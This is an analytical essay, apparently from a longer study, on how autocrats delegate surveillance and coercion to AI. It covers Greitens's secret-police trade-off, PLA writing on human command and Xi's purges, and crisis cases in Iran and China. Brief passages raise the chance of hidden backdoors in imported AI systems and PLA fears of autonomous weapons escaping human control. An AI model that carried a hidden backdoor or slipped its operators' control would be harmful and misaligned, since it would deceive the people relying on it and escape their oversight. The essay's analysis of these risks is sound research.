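In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), Greitens argues that no single design for a secret police force protects a ruler well against both the elite and the public. A ruler who mainly fears a coup splits the work among rival agencies and staffs them from a narrow, trusted group, such as his own region or ethnic community. One who mainly fears a revolt wants a single coordinated service that recruits from all parts of society, because it will gather more information and interpret it better.

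A security force designed to prevent coups has worse intelligence. Its agencies compete instead of sharing what they know, and its officers have few ties to the people they watch. Because they cannot tell who the real opponents are, they use violence more widely. Greitens compares Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek's government brought its rival services together in the 1950s and violence declined, with the Philippines, where Ferdinand Marcos divided his services, favoured men from his home region and presided over more killing and torture.

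Applied to AI, the argument predicts how a regime will arrange its systems more than how many it will buy, so two equally insecure rulers could spend the same amount and build very different systems. A ruler who fears the public is likely to want a single platform that combines faces, phone records and travel data, because combining them helps find more dissidents. One who fears the interior minister is likely to deny the minister control of that platform and divide the data among agencies, even though each agency would then have less information. This would protect him against the agencies' chiefs, but not against a flaw in software that all the agencies use.

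Protests may have become a greater threat to autocracies relative to coups. In Frantz and colleagues' count, coups ended about a third of the 198 regimes that collapsed between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16%. Between 2001 and 2017, coups ended about 9% and protests 23%. The later figures rest on few cases, probably about three coups and eight protest movements. The count also covers only the fall of whole regimes, so it omits palace coups that replaced a leader but kept the regime, which are the ones a leader would mind most. Still, if rulers have noticed the same trend, Greitens's argument implies that more of them should now want unified systems.

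AI could also weaken the trade-off Greitens describes. Cameras can recognise faces in any region, including those where a secret policeman from elsewhere may not understand local gossip. A ruler could then staff his service with a small group of relatives and still identify people throughout the country. This would suit personalist rulers best, since they are the most likely to recruit narrowly. AI would help less with judging what people intend, because fear itself spoils the data, as Yang found.

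### Repression under one-man rule

Personalist rule seems to increase repression. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues used a graded measure of personalism in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* and found that repression rises as a leader concentrates power. Personalist rulers should therefore have more coercive work that they could delegate to AI, but a ruler who orders more arrests may hire more police instead.

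*Digital Repression in Autocracies* finds that dictatorships that increased digital repression also made more use of torture and killing. Frantz and colleagues conclude that digital tools make the older methods more precise instead of replacing them. This is evidence against the idea that autocrats already use technology to do without human enforcers, though the data stop in 2017, before most of today's AI existed.

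Hun Sen's increasingly personalist regime in Cambodia combined digital repression with violence. After a fraudulent election in 2013, thousands of people protested against his government. The government used force against them, briefly blocked Facebook, closed internet cafes and set up a "Cyber War Team" to look for hostile posts. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. Frantz and colleagues credit the digital measures, but the government used violence at the same time, so it is unclear which of them worked. Hun Sen staffed the new team with loyal people who monitored posts themselves, and he did not delegate decisions to software.

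It is also unclear whether digital repression keeps dictators in office. In their 2023 chapter, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor write that it makes autocracies more durable, noting that the 37 of 91 dictatorships that fell between 2000 and 2017 had lower digital repression on average than the survivors. But the 2020 paper reports only a small, statistically insignificant link with durability, and its stronger finding is that protests become less likely.

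### Buying a system without the engineers to check it

Personalist regimes may be the most eager to give security work to machines but the least able to build them. Way and Weeks expected the habits that weaken a personalist ruler's army, such as promotion for loyalty and constant suspicion, to slow a nuclear weapons programme too. They cite research by Jacques Hymans and Alexander Montgomery, who found that regimes run through personal patronage take longer to complete nuclear programmes. One-man rule does not always cause such delays. Stalin dominated the Soviet Union completely but kept a large and capable bureaucracy, and he had a bomb by 1949.

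A ruler can avoid this problem with AI by importing the technology. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed about one spy for every 66 citizens. Frantz and colleagues note that a government can now buy a surveillance system and train a small group of officials to run it, often with Chinese help. By 2019, the Chinese company Huawei had installed such technology in more than a dozen authoritarian states. A personalist ruler who could never have built a Stasi, let alone a nuclear bomb, can therefore still adopt AI.

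The few people trained to operate an AI system may not be able to inspect its code. A regime that spends years building a nuclear weapon at home ends up with its own experts who know how the weapon works, but one that imports a finished AI system may have nobody who could find a backdoor. A party-based regime with its own AI industry is better placed to find one, although its engineers would answer to the party as well as to its leader.

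Foreign suppliers can also keep control openly. The United States can withhold spare parts and ammunition from countries that break its rules on drones, and even France once needed American permission to deploy armed drones. An autocrat who replaced his palace guard with imported machines would give their supplier similar control over his safety. Using the same supplier's cameras would be much less risky, because he would still have the guard if they stopped working.

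## What Chinese party and military writing says about AI and command

China has its own AI industry, so its leaders have less to fear from foreign suppliers than most autocrats do. They still have to decide how much authority to give AI in an army that could one day turn on them. Writers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have discussed this in print for years. Their articles are rare evidence about delegation, but they include only what the regime allows to be published and don't show how much it actually delegates to AI.

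### The Party and the gun

The PLA serves the Chinese Communist Party directly, under the rule that "the Party commands the gun". Only the party's Central Military Commission can mobilise the army, as Chen explains in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*. Xi Jinping chairs the commission, which normally has seven members.

In the army, a commander and a political commissar lead a unit together. The commander runs operations, and the commissar answers to the party for the unit's loyalty and discipline. SOFREP's *The Paper Dragon's Claws*, a harsh assessment of the PLA, puts the commissar's authority at or above the commander's and blames the arrangement for paralysis. Party committees also have a large say in promotions. Wuthnow's *Can Xi Jinping Control the PLA?* adds that Xi moved commanders and commissars between posts, so the two officers running a unit had usually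 not known each other for long, which makes it harder for them to cover for each other.

These controls work only on people. If a machine chooses targets or plans a campaign, some of the control passes to the people who wrote, trained and updated it, and they may work for a company that has no commissar. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, writes that giving up an operator's control of a weapon to its software is unacceptable under current PLA doctrine. In Metcalf's view, the PLA's main difficulty is benefiting from autonomous weapons while giving the party the absolute control it demands.

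The rule may leave some room for machines. It governs who may send the army into action, so a drone that picks its own targets after the commission has ordered an attack does not obviously break it. According to Chen, front-line drones and robot dogs are getting more freedom to move and fire, while humans keep command at headquarters. Robot dogs may therefore act alone long before headquarters computers do. That sequence would suit a ruler who fears a coup, because whoever or whatever commands headquarters might be able to seize the capital, which a robot dog could not do by itself.

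### Counting articles in the army's newspaper

*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) is the largest study of PLA writing on AI and command. Lim collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's official newspaper. About 57,000 of them dealt with AI, command or party control. Lim counted the articles stating that a human commander keeps final authority over operations that use AI. The last row of the table shows that count as a share of the AI articles.

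| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Assert the human commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Share of AI articles with that assertion | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

Most of the increase comes from the PLA Daily's growing coverage of AI. If the share of AI articles asserting human authority had stayed at its 2018 level, there would have been about 117 of them in 2025, so wider coverage explains about two thirds of the rise from 45 to 153. Articles that discuss AI together with command are a fairer comparison, because an article on repairing drones has little reason to mention who is in charge. The number of these articles also roughly tripled, so the share that assert human authority hardly changed. The newspaper has repeated the point more often without giving it much more emphasis, but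 it has not weakened the point during eight years of growing enthusiasm for AI.

Lim produced the counts by searching the full text of articles for combinations of terms and nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". No person or trained classifier sorted the articles, so an article could count as supporting human authority even if it described a human in the loop as a stage that armies will outgrow, or reported that the Americans require one. Lim accepts that the figures show how often the newspaper uses certain language and are not a close reading of each article.

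Lim also writes that the idea of replacing commanders gets almost no support in the newspaper, but does not say how many articles favour it. Earlier studies, based on close reading of far fewer articles, found some that favour it.

### Writers who expect machines to take over

*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021), a study for the American research organisation CNA, analysed 52 Chinese articles from October 2017 to December 2020, 69% of them published by the PLA Daily. Most of the writers wanted people to stay in command, especially of strategy, but would let machines do a good deal by themselves in combat. One warned that complete autonomy would be a disaster for humanity. A minority expected war to become so fast and complicated that machines would replace people altogether.

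Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite the same two PLA Daily articles from 2019 both as examples of the argument that machines cannot match human ingenuity and as predictions that machines will push people out of decision-making. A keyword search could easily count such an article as a defence of human command.

*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviews all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned AI and 40 discussed its use in military decisions. Some writers worried that unmanned weapons might escape control and wanted a human in the loop. Others described three phases in which AI would first help commanders by finding similar battles in history, then write whole operational plans from a commander's guidance, and finally dominate decisions from planning through combat. Takagi reports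 the argument that AI will probably reach the last phase, since it has already outscored 90% of candidates on the American bar exam and might likewise surpass most commanders.

PLA writers defend human command with arguments about ability and responsibility. Many of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample say that war is an art as well as a science, and that machines lack creativity, daring and political conviction. Some cite Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars. Takagi found a similar argument, that humans will rule the battlefield, but only until AI surpasses human intelligence. The articles Lim describes argue instead that only a human commander can bear the risk of war and answer for the result. Better AI weakens the argument about ability but does not overcome this one. A party that controls its army by rewarding and punishing officers has an obvious reason to agree,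 because it needs a person to hold responsible.

PLA writers rarely give that reason. In Lim's collection, articles that defend human command on operational grounds outnumber those that cite party control by well over 20 to one. Metcalf likewise found no discussion of the party's interests in the texts on AI ethics he reviewed, although PLA writing on military ethics in general is full of it. He suggests that the party's role may be too obvious to mention. The idea that the party resists autonomous machines because it fears losing control of the army is therefore largely an inference by outsiders. The inference is plausible, but officers in democracies, who have no party to protect, make the same arguments about responsibility.

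The PLA has also built an AI that commands by itself, though only in simulated wars. In 2024, engineers led by Jia Chenxing at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College described a "virtual commander" that holds supreme command in computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. They modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, personalities and flaws. Chen links its confinement to the laboratory to the ban on AI leading the armed forces. But any army would keep an experimental commander in a simulator, whatever its politics, so the confinement is weak evidence of the party's fears. The project shows that the ban has not stopped the PLA from developing one.

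### The purges as a test of elite threat

A purge is a strong hint that a ruler fears his generals, which researchers can rarely observe directly. In January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. In August they lost their seats on the state's version of the Central Military Commission, which left two active members, including Xi (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). The party and the army expelled both men in September (China Military, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military*, 2026). In November, Mann (2026) wrote in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* that five of the seven seats were still empty.

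The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimates that China has probably purged more than 100 senior officers since 2022 (cited in Li 2026, *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*). Lim quotes an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key posts have a permanent holder and nearly half have a temporary one.

*Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (Ruberry 2026) reports that the official accusations were disloyalty and corruption, but a purge does not prove that anyone was plotting. Lim considers the real reasons uncertain and mentions a theory that the two generals disagreed with Xi about how quickly the PLA could modernise. Xi may have been removing rivals, corrupt officers or men who told him unwelcome things. In each case, he had stopped trusting his army's commanders, and elite threat is supposed to encourage delegation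 by creating such distrust.

So far Xi has dealt with the problem by changing personnel. The only other member left on the commission is Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. He joined the Politburo, one of the party's highest bodies, in November 2026, according to the journalist Mark Antonio Wright's *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (2026). Egorov and Sonin's model predicts this trade of competence for loyalty. *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), in The Straits Times, similarly describes tighter control for Xi but more doubt about whether the army is ready for war.

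### Whether AI is to make up for the missing officers

Lim argues that Xi's distrust of his commanders explains both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI, because Xi removes the commanders and hopes that machines will replace their knowledge.

The main evidence is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many sought decision-support systems, which gather information and suggest what to do. The study's summary states that the PLA sees these systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps, but its conclusions say only that the PLA "may" be interested in them for this reason. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by the same researchers that was reprinted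 on QOSHE, says that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and may be tempted to use AI as an alternative to weak, inexperienced officers.

A request for bids is good evidence of what the PLA wants a system to do, but weaker evidence of why. None of the 52 articles by PLA writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey proposes AI as a remedy for bad officers. This omission is significant because the PLA openly criticises its officers. It uses the slogan "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises.

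The timing is not clear evidence that the purges were the cause either. In October 2017, Xi told the PLA to speed up its use of AI. Wuthnow dates the two main waves of purges to 2014–2016 and to the period since mid-2023, so the drive for AI began between them. The requests overlap with the second wave, but without a comparable count from calmer years, we can't tell whether they increased because of it. Many are for systems to counter American strengths, for example by finding US ships and submarines. A military preparing to face the United States would want such systems even if its leader trusted all its generals.

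Inexperience and disloyalty also require different kinds of AI system. A system that only recommends can help a loyal but inexperienced officer, but it does much less about a disloyal one, who can ignore the recommendation or use it against the ruler. To guard against disloyalty, a ruler would need systems that act without officers or watch them. *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) suggests that if corruption at the top continues, China's leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty. But the paper also lists political risk among the obstacles and considers an AI "command brain" a distant prospect.

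The PLA has already requested systems for watching people. One request was for software to score personnel and give early warning about them, based on how many dangerous websites, such as gambling or loan sites, they had registered with. Probasco and colleagues could not always tell whether the "users" to be monitored in other requests were soldiers or outsiders. If they were soldiers, the PLA would be adopting AI but delegating very little to it.

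Officers could also delegate more to AI without any change in doctrine. Suppose an inexperienced officer, whose predecessor has just disappeared, receives a recommendation from a system that Beijing approved. If he follows it and fails, he can blame the system, but if he rejects it and fails, he may look disloyal. He will probably approve whatever it recommends, so his final authority would be only formal. Officers might instead delegate less. CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* argues that the PLA's centralised decision-making may keep it from making good use of decision support. An officer who has to ask his superiors before every move gains little from quick advice.

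### What frightened officers report

Even if Xi wants AI to replace the judgement lost in the purges, the purges may also distort the information AI needs. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) describes subordinates who filter intelligence to match what leaders expect, and warns that this could give Beijing a false sense of readiness. Lim applies the same concern to AI. An officer who has seen his superiors purged has reason to exaggerate his unit's readiness, and his report may then go into the AI system that is supposed to correct human error.

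The damage depends on where a system gets its data. A program that finds submarines learns mostly from sensor data, so false readiness reports do not affect it. Decision-support systems are much more exposed to false reports because they may use readiness assessments, supply records and personnel files. The purges should therefore do the most harm to the tools a ruler would want to replace experienced staff. Yang found a related problem among Chinese civilians, whose self-censorship made it harder for AI to recognise dissent.

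China's military leaders know that officers fake results. Disciplinary rules from the end of 2025 warn against faking preparations for war and inventing training results. The PLA Daily discussed the quality of AI data in 77 articles in 2025, up from nine in 2018. The term "data fabrication" appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But Lim searched in several ways and found no article saying that purges give officers a reason to lie and that the lies could then mislead military AI.

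Lim notes that PLA experts may not have seen the connection, or may see it but be unable to publish it. The second seems more likely because they write so much about both halves of the problem. Either way, nobody can debate it in the army's main newspaper. Writers may be franker in classified channels, but even there they would have to tell Xi that his own campaign caused the problem.

### Restraint, bargaining or a message for foreigners

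Lim sees a conflict between the army's claim that commanders are irreplaceable and Xi's removal of them. On this reading, Xi is imposing a reliance on machines that the army has never endorsed. But the PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and Lim notes that nothing appears in it without authorisation. If Xi objected to the paper's position on human authority, he could have had it changed. A simpler explanation is that he wants both AI that advises and a human commander he can hold responsible.

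Officers might also be using these texts to bargain for their jobs. Lim allows for this, since the argument that only commanders can bear responsibility also protects commanders' standing. If officers were bargaining, they should have made the argument more insistently as the purges grew, but by the fairest comparison its share of coverage had barely changed by 2025. The months after January 2026, when Xi turned on the most senior general, would be a better test, but Lim does not give a separate count of these assertions for 2026.

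Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, studied 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Many of the writers doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for war, fearing that it would hit friendly forces, kill civilians or escalate a conflict. They were writing mainly for other Chinese experts, so their doubts are hard to read as reassurance for foreigners. Because Bresnick chose articles that discussed obstacles, the study cannot show how common such doubts are, and self-censorship may have hidden others.

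China also promises less restraint in its diplomacy than in its military writing. Pollpeter and Kerrigan describe a 2018 position paper for the United Nations in which China supported a ban only on lethal weapons that operate with no human control at all. Such a ban would permit the great majority of autonomous weapons. A government trying to reassure foreigners would surely have made its strongest promises in its diplomacy.

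That leaves genuine restraint as the best explanation of the three, at least for command at the top. The restraint may not last. Metcalf expects the PLA to adopt fully autonomous weapons once it is satisfied that it can control them. The restraint also need not come from regime insecurity. The PLA Daily was already publishing the same argument in 2018, well before the current purges, and the writers Bresnick cites worry mostly about technology that does not work properly.

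### What the PLA has asked for and what it has shown

At China's Victory Day parade in September 2025, the PLA displayed ground robots, aerial and underwater drones, and uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft. The display confirms that the PLA is adopting unmanned weapons, but a parade cannot show whether a person has to approve each shot.

One of the requests for bids sought a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Nobody can direct 80 aircraft individually, so software would have to make many of the smaller decisions, even if a person set the goal. Most of the requests had modest budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues could not establish whether the projects worked or whether the PLA put them into service. Counting requests therefore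 measures delegation even less well than counting completed contracts, which Beraja and colleagues did for local police.

An earlier CSET study covered 343 AI contracts from 2020. Command systems and automated targeting software were the least common of its seven kinds of purchase, and most of them seemed designed to support human decisions. The later requests show much more interest in command, but the two studies used different records, so they do not establish how fast that interest grew.

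This evidence is consistent with the texts. The PLA is buying machines that find targets, recommend plans and coordinate drones, but the contracts and the parade show no system in service that takes over a commander's authority. The evidence would look much the same if the PLA had such a system and kept it secret. Nouwens writes that there is too little reliable information to say accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

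### Whether the gun still belongs to the Party

Whether the PLA answers to the party or to Xi personally matters for comparing regimes. Frantz and colleagues judged in 2018 that Xi was not yet a personalist dictator, and Wuthnow, writing in early 2025, still saw limits on his power. Xi had mostly followed the rules on promotion and retirement, had let the PLA investigate its own officers, and had rarely dismissed operational commanders. His purges removed only a small share of the generals, whereas Stalin's in the 1930s removed almost every army, corps and division commander.

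Events in 2026 have made part of that assessment outdated. Xi has removed both the chief of operational planning and Zhang Youxia, a confidant he had kept on past the normal retirement age. Even Zhong Shaojun, the civilian aide Xi had brought into the army to help run the commission's office, lost his seat in the national legislature in August.

Lim argues that a commission of two cannot function as a party committee, and that one meeting of the party's Central Committee could fill the vacancies. Xi has evidently been content to leave them open. He has heavily promoted the "chairman responsibility system", under which the chairman decides all major military questions himself.

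The Politburo approved the commission's reports on Zhang and Liu before they were expelled, so Xi still acts through party bodies. But this is weak evidence of a check on him if Politburo members owe him their positions. In how it controls the army, China in 2026 looks much closer to a personalist regime than to a party-based one, but this change may not extend to local policing or economic policy.

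Lim's counts cover most of the period in which this happened. The published line on human command stayed almost the same between 2018 and 2025, as Xi's hold on the army tightened. More personal rule did not, by itself, lead the PLA to endorse more delegation. But the meaning of that line may have changed. When the commission was working, human authority included several senior officers who could question an order or a faulty system. Now five seats are empty, and the only member besides Xi who could do so is Zhang Shengmin, whose job has been to investigate officers for disloyalty.

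## What threatened rulers relied on in a crisis

A ruler who faces a crowd or a mutiny has less time to deliberate than PLA officers debating human command, and has to use whatever seems most likely to work at the time. Iran, China, Russia and Myanmar have all had such crises since 2020, and all four governments already had some automated surveillance or control in place.

| Crisis | Threat | Systems in place and their level of delegation | What the ruler relied on at the peak | What changed afterwards |
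|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, January 2026 | Mass | Face recognition and phone tracking (identify) | Live fire, militias, a communications shutdown | Conditional internet access, a hunt for protesters |
| Iran, war from February 2026 | Foreign, with fear of revolt | The same | Checkpoints, arrests, executions | More arrests and executions |
| China, November 2022 | Mass | Health codes (close to acting alone), cameras (identify) | Police, then a concession | The codes lost their power over movement |
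| Russia, June 2023 | Elite | Face recognition in the Moscow metro (identify) | A negotiated deal | Heavy weapons for the National Guard |
| Myanmar, from February 2021 | Mass, then armed revolt | Face-recognition cameras (identify) | Soldiers and air strikes | More cameras, conscription |

No ruler in the table relied mainly on AI when the danger was greatest. This is only weak evidence that they were reluctant to use it, because no AI system of the time could clear a street or stop an armoured column. The cases are better evidence of rulers' willingness to use AI for tasks that machines could already do, such as recognising a face, cutting off a phone or barring someone from a train.

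The choice of cases also limits what they can show. This section uses these four because journalists and investigators documented them well, which favours large and bloody crises and leaves out any uprising that surveillance quietly prevented. All four regimes also survived, so the table omits rulers whose troops deserted, who have the best reason to want machines. Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria, for example, fell in December 2024 when his army stopped fighting. Because the four regimes differ both in type and in the threat they faced, the cases cannot show whether personalist rulers behave differently from parties or juntas.

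### Iran's cameras and the dress code

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair. In September 2022, Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her over her headscarf, and protests spread under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom". At least 551 people died in the crackdown, according to *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran in 2025* by Sato (2026), the UN's special rapporteur on Iran. The government responded to the protests by installing street cameras that use AI to pick out women with uncovered hair, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian.

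Iran had been buying face recognition software for some time. Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026), in *Eyes of Iran*, an investigation for the journalists' network Forbidden Stories, used leaked contracts to show that Iran secretly acquired the Russian program FindFace in 2019. A November 2020 contract, for about €80,000, covered software that could search recorded video and pictures for 100 million faces. A 2021 contract, for about €180,000, covered live recognition on 200 cameras. The users included the Ministry of Intelligence and the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects Iran's ruling system and answers directly to its Supreme Leader. The program can also list the people a target meets.

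The first agreement dates from August 2019, a few months before a wave of economic protests and three years before Amini's death. Iran seems to have bought before its worst unrest, whereas the Chinese prefectures that Beraja and colleagues studied bought mostly in the quarter after unrest. But Iran had also seen large protests before 2019, and the purchase may have been a late reaction to those. The prices were low enough that even a mildly worried government could have paid them.

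It is unclear how much of Iran this software covers. In a study described by the trade publication Biometric Update, the analysis group Raaznet argues that Iran lacks sophisticated face-recognition cameras. Raaznet says the authorities match pictures from ordinary traffic and bank cameras against identity-card and SIM-card records. Both accounts describe systems that only identify people, and both could be right, since 200 live cameras would cover a few metro stations and leave the rest of the country to the cruder method.

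Enforcement of Iran's dress code may have gone further toward automation. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, sees a partial shift from mass detention to warnings by text message, often followed by fines that also raise money. Noon Post reports nearly a million messages in 2023, about 2,700 a day. If no officer checks them before they go out, the system is acting alone, though the penalty is usually only a fine. People still do some of the monitoring. UN investigators described an app for reporting women without a headscarf, according to Global Issues' *Iran protests* (2025).

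Surveillance technology did not solve the Iranian government's problem of enforcing the hijab law. In October 2025, UN News (2025) carried reports that surveillance had intensified and that the morality police were patrolling again. Kaviani's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* reports that patrols have largely vanished from the streets and uncovered hair is common, although the law remains. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* describes renewed patrols and a new "moral security" court in the capital. By September 2026, with war and economic trouble adding to the pressure, the state was reluctant to crack down, according to the Associated Press' *Iran hesitates to clamp down on defiance of headscarf rules* (2026).

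The cameras can find far more women with uncovered hair than the government dares to punish, so detection probably does not limit enforcement. In this area, a more dangerous situation seems to have made the state use its power less, whether officers or machines did the detecting.

### The uprising of January 2026

Protests over Iran's collapsing economy began on 28 December 2025 and soon reached all 31 provinces. The government was conciliatory at first. On the evening of 8 January it cut internet, mobile and landline service, and killings increased sharply soon afterwards. The next day, the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint", according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026).

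Iran's rulers relied on armed people. The UN's investigators list police special forces, the Revolutionary Guards, plainclothes agents and the Basij, a volunteer militia that the Guards run. Witnesses in and around Tehran saw them fire on crowds with shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns, though a police commander said his officers had used no firearms. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that foreign Shia militias took part.

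Nobody has established how many people died. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) rejects the government's figure as not credible. Sato cites HRANA, an Iranian activists' news agency that separates confirmed deaths from those it is still checking. IntelliNews' *At least 12,000 dead in Iranian demonstrations, new report states* repeats higher estimates, which come partly from medical staff. The highest estimate comes from Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the government. Its article *36,500 deaths in context* (Anvari, 2026) compares that estimate with the tolls of wars and other crackdowns.

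| Deaths | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,117 | Iranian government | All deaths, including security forces; it calls 690 of the dead "terrorists" or "rioters" |
| At least 3,428 | Iran Human Rights | Killings documented by 22 January |
| 7,015 | HRANA, cited by Sato | Deaths confirmed by 15 February, with 11,744 more under review |
| 12,000 to 20,000 | IntelliNews | Estimates from activists, medical staff and families |
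| More than 30,000 | Abdelilah and Métézeau | Early estimates for 8 and 9 January |
| 36,500 | Anvari | Iran International's figure |

If HRANA confirmed every case it had under review in mid-February, its total would be about 18,800. The two highest figures are well above that, but they could still be right, because the shutdown and threats against families made deaths hard to document.

Even if the lowest figure is correct, many members of the security forces obeyed orders to fire on their fellow citizens. Paine's model may explain this, since members of the Guards and the Basij might well have expected to lose everything under the next government. A ruler whose forces will obey such orders has little need for armed robots, but he cannot be sure they will obey until he gives the order.

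Technology had a supporting role at the peak of the crisis. Gulf News' *Drones, automation and speed*, citing CNN, reports that Iran combined surveillance drones with the blackout and lethal force. One cybersecurity researcher told Abdelilah and Métézeau that he assumed FindFace was in use, but nobody has been able to verify this. The blackout must also have hampered surveillance, because people who cannot post or send messages leave less data to analyse. When the danger was greatest, the regime evidently cared more about stopping protesters from organising than about monitoring them.

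### Finding the protesters afterwards

Face recognition is more useful after a demonstration than during it, because the police can save footage, identify the people in it and arrest them when officers are free. CircleID, a website about the internet industry, reports that the authorities compiled lists of suspected protesters from phone locations, intercepted online activity and face recognition. Some people received a text saying that the state had recorded their "presence at illegal gatherings". Others lost their SIM cards or had trouble with their bank accounts.

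The New York Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026) reports that people said face recognition and location data had wrongly identified them. A phone's location doesn't show whether its owner is protesting on a street or lives there.

Arrests still took a great deal of human work. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) gives an estimate of more than 50,000 arrests by mid-February. This was about a thousand a day since the protests began. Software can produce a list of 50,000 names overnight, but officers have to find, hold and question the people on it. Better identification may therefore increase a regime's need for reliable people.

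The clearest policy change concerned the internet. When service returned after about three weeks, the government blocked the global network except for selected platforms. Sato reports that in some institutions, people can reach international services only after registering or passing a security check. Sato considers this a shift from occasional shutdowns to access that the state can withdraw from anyone. Using software to enforce such a rule on millions of people at once would be a kind of delegation. But this doesn't require AI, and officials still decide who qualifies.

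### The war and the hacked cameras

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and an Israeli strike killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran had installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to protests. *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026) cites two people with knowledge of the operation who said that Israel had used the city's street cameras to help track Khamenei. One of them said that Israel had hacked almost all the city's traffic cameras years earlier and was sending the data to servers in Israel. Algorithms helped work out where people lived, which routes they took to work and who protected them.

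This is machine failure at the lowest level of delegation, since the cameras had no authority over anyone. They may have worked perfectly, but someone else was also using them. A ruler can ignore a false report from such a system, but a foreign enemy can exploit it just by seeing the footage. More complete surveillance of the capital lets an intruder learn more about the ruler and his guards.

Israel used other intelligence besides the cameras to kill Khamenei, and might have found him without them. A former Israeli security official told Kang and Mednick that such operations combine many sources and use cameras mainly to confirm who is present. Khamenei is still a plausible first example of a ruler who lost power partly because his own surveillance system failed, a kind of case absent from Svolik's data.

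The danger was already public knowledge. Hackers had broken into Iranian cameras repeatedly since 2021, and Israel reportedly used Tehran's cameras in the June 2025 war to find a meeting of the country's top security council. Five months before Khamenei's death, a senior member of parliament told the Iranian press that "all the cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel". The leadership kept the cameras anyway, perhaps because it feared crowds more than hackers or expected to fix the problem in time. Sanctions made a fix difficult, since much of the country ran on old or pirated software.

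Wartime control at home depended even more visibly on people. The Basij set up checkpoints in and around major cities, and in late March a Guards official announced that volunteers as young as 12 could staff them. Reuters' *Fearing economic collapse after war, Iran cracks down on dissent* (2026) treats this as a sign of a manpower shortage. Israel was also bombing some of the checkpoints. Iran would probably have used machines to stop and search cars if it had been able to build or buy them. The authorities also filled the streets with supporters most nights, apparently to keep protesters from occupying them. Machines could not have fully replaced these supporters, because they would not have shown that anyone supported the government.

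The Middle East Forum's *Iran Is Terrified of the ‘Day After’ the War* argues that Iran's leaders could not trust their own forces to put down another uprising, and cites the redeployment of the Popular Mobilization Forces, which are Iraqi militias. The Forum is an advocacy group hostile to the Iranian government, so its reading of the leaders' motives calls for caution. Foreign fighters would give a ruler some of the advantage expected of robots because they have no relatives in the crowd, but they have their own commanders and interests.

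By October, Iran was seeing its fiercest repression in decades, according to Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026), which interviewed more than 75 people. Its examples show security forces combining surveillance with older methods. After an Iranian student in Istanbul posted on Instagram in support of the protesters, intelligence officers went to her family's home in Iran and threatened to arrest her mother. A program could have found her posts, but officers had to make the visit. Many Iranians told Reuters that fear was keeping people off the streets.

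### China's health codes after the protests

China's pandemic health codes gave software more direct power over people than any system Iran is known to have used. In 2022, local officials in Henan used that power for a purpose unrelated to disease when they turned bank depositors' codes red. Discipline inspectors in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, later counted 1,317 depositors with red codes and announced punishments for five officials.

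The officials in charge of the software caused this failure by overriding it in a way that embarrassed Beijing. Punishing them was the ordinary remedy for disobedient staff, but it left the codes in place, so the next official would face the same temptation.

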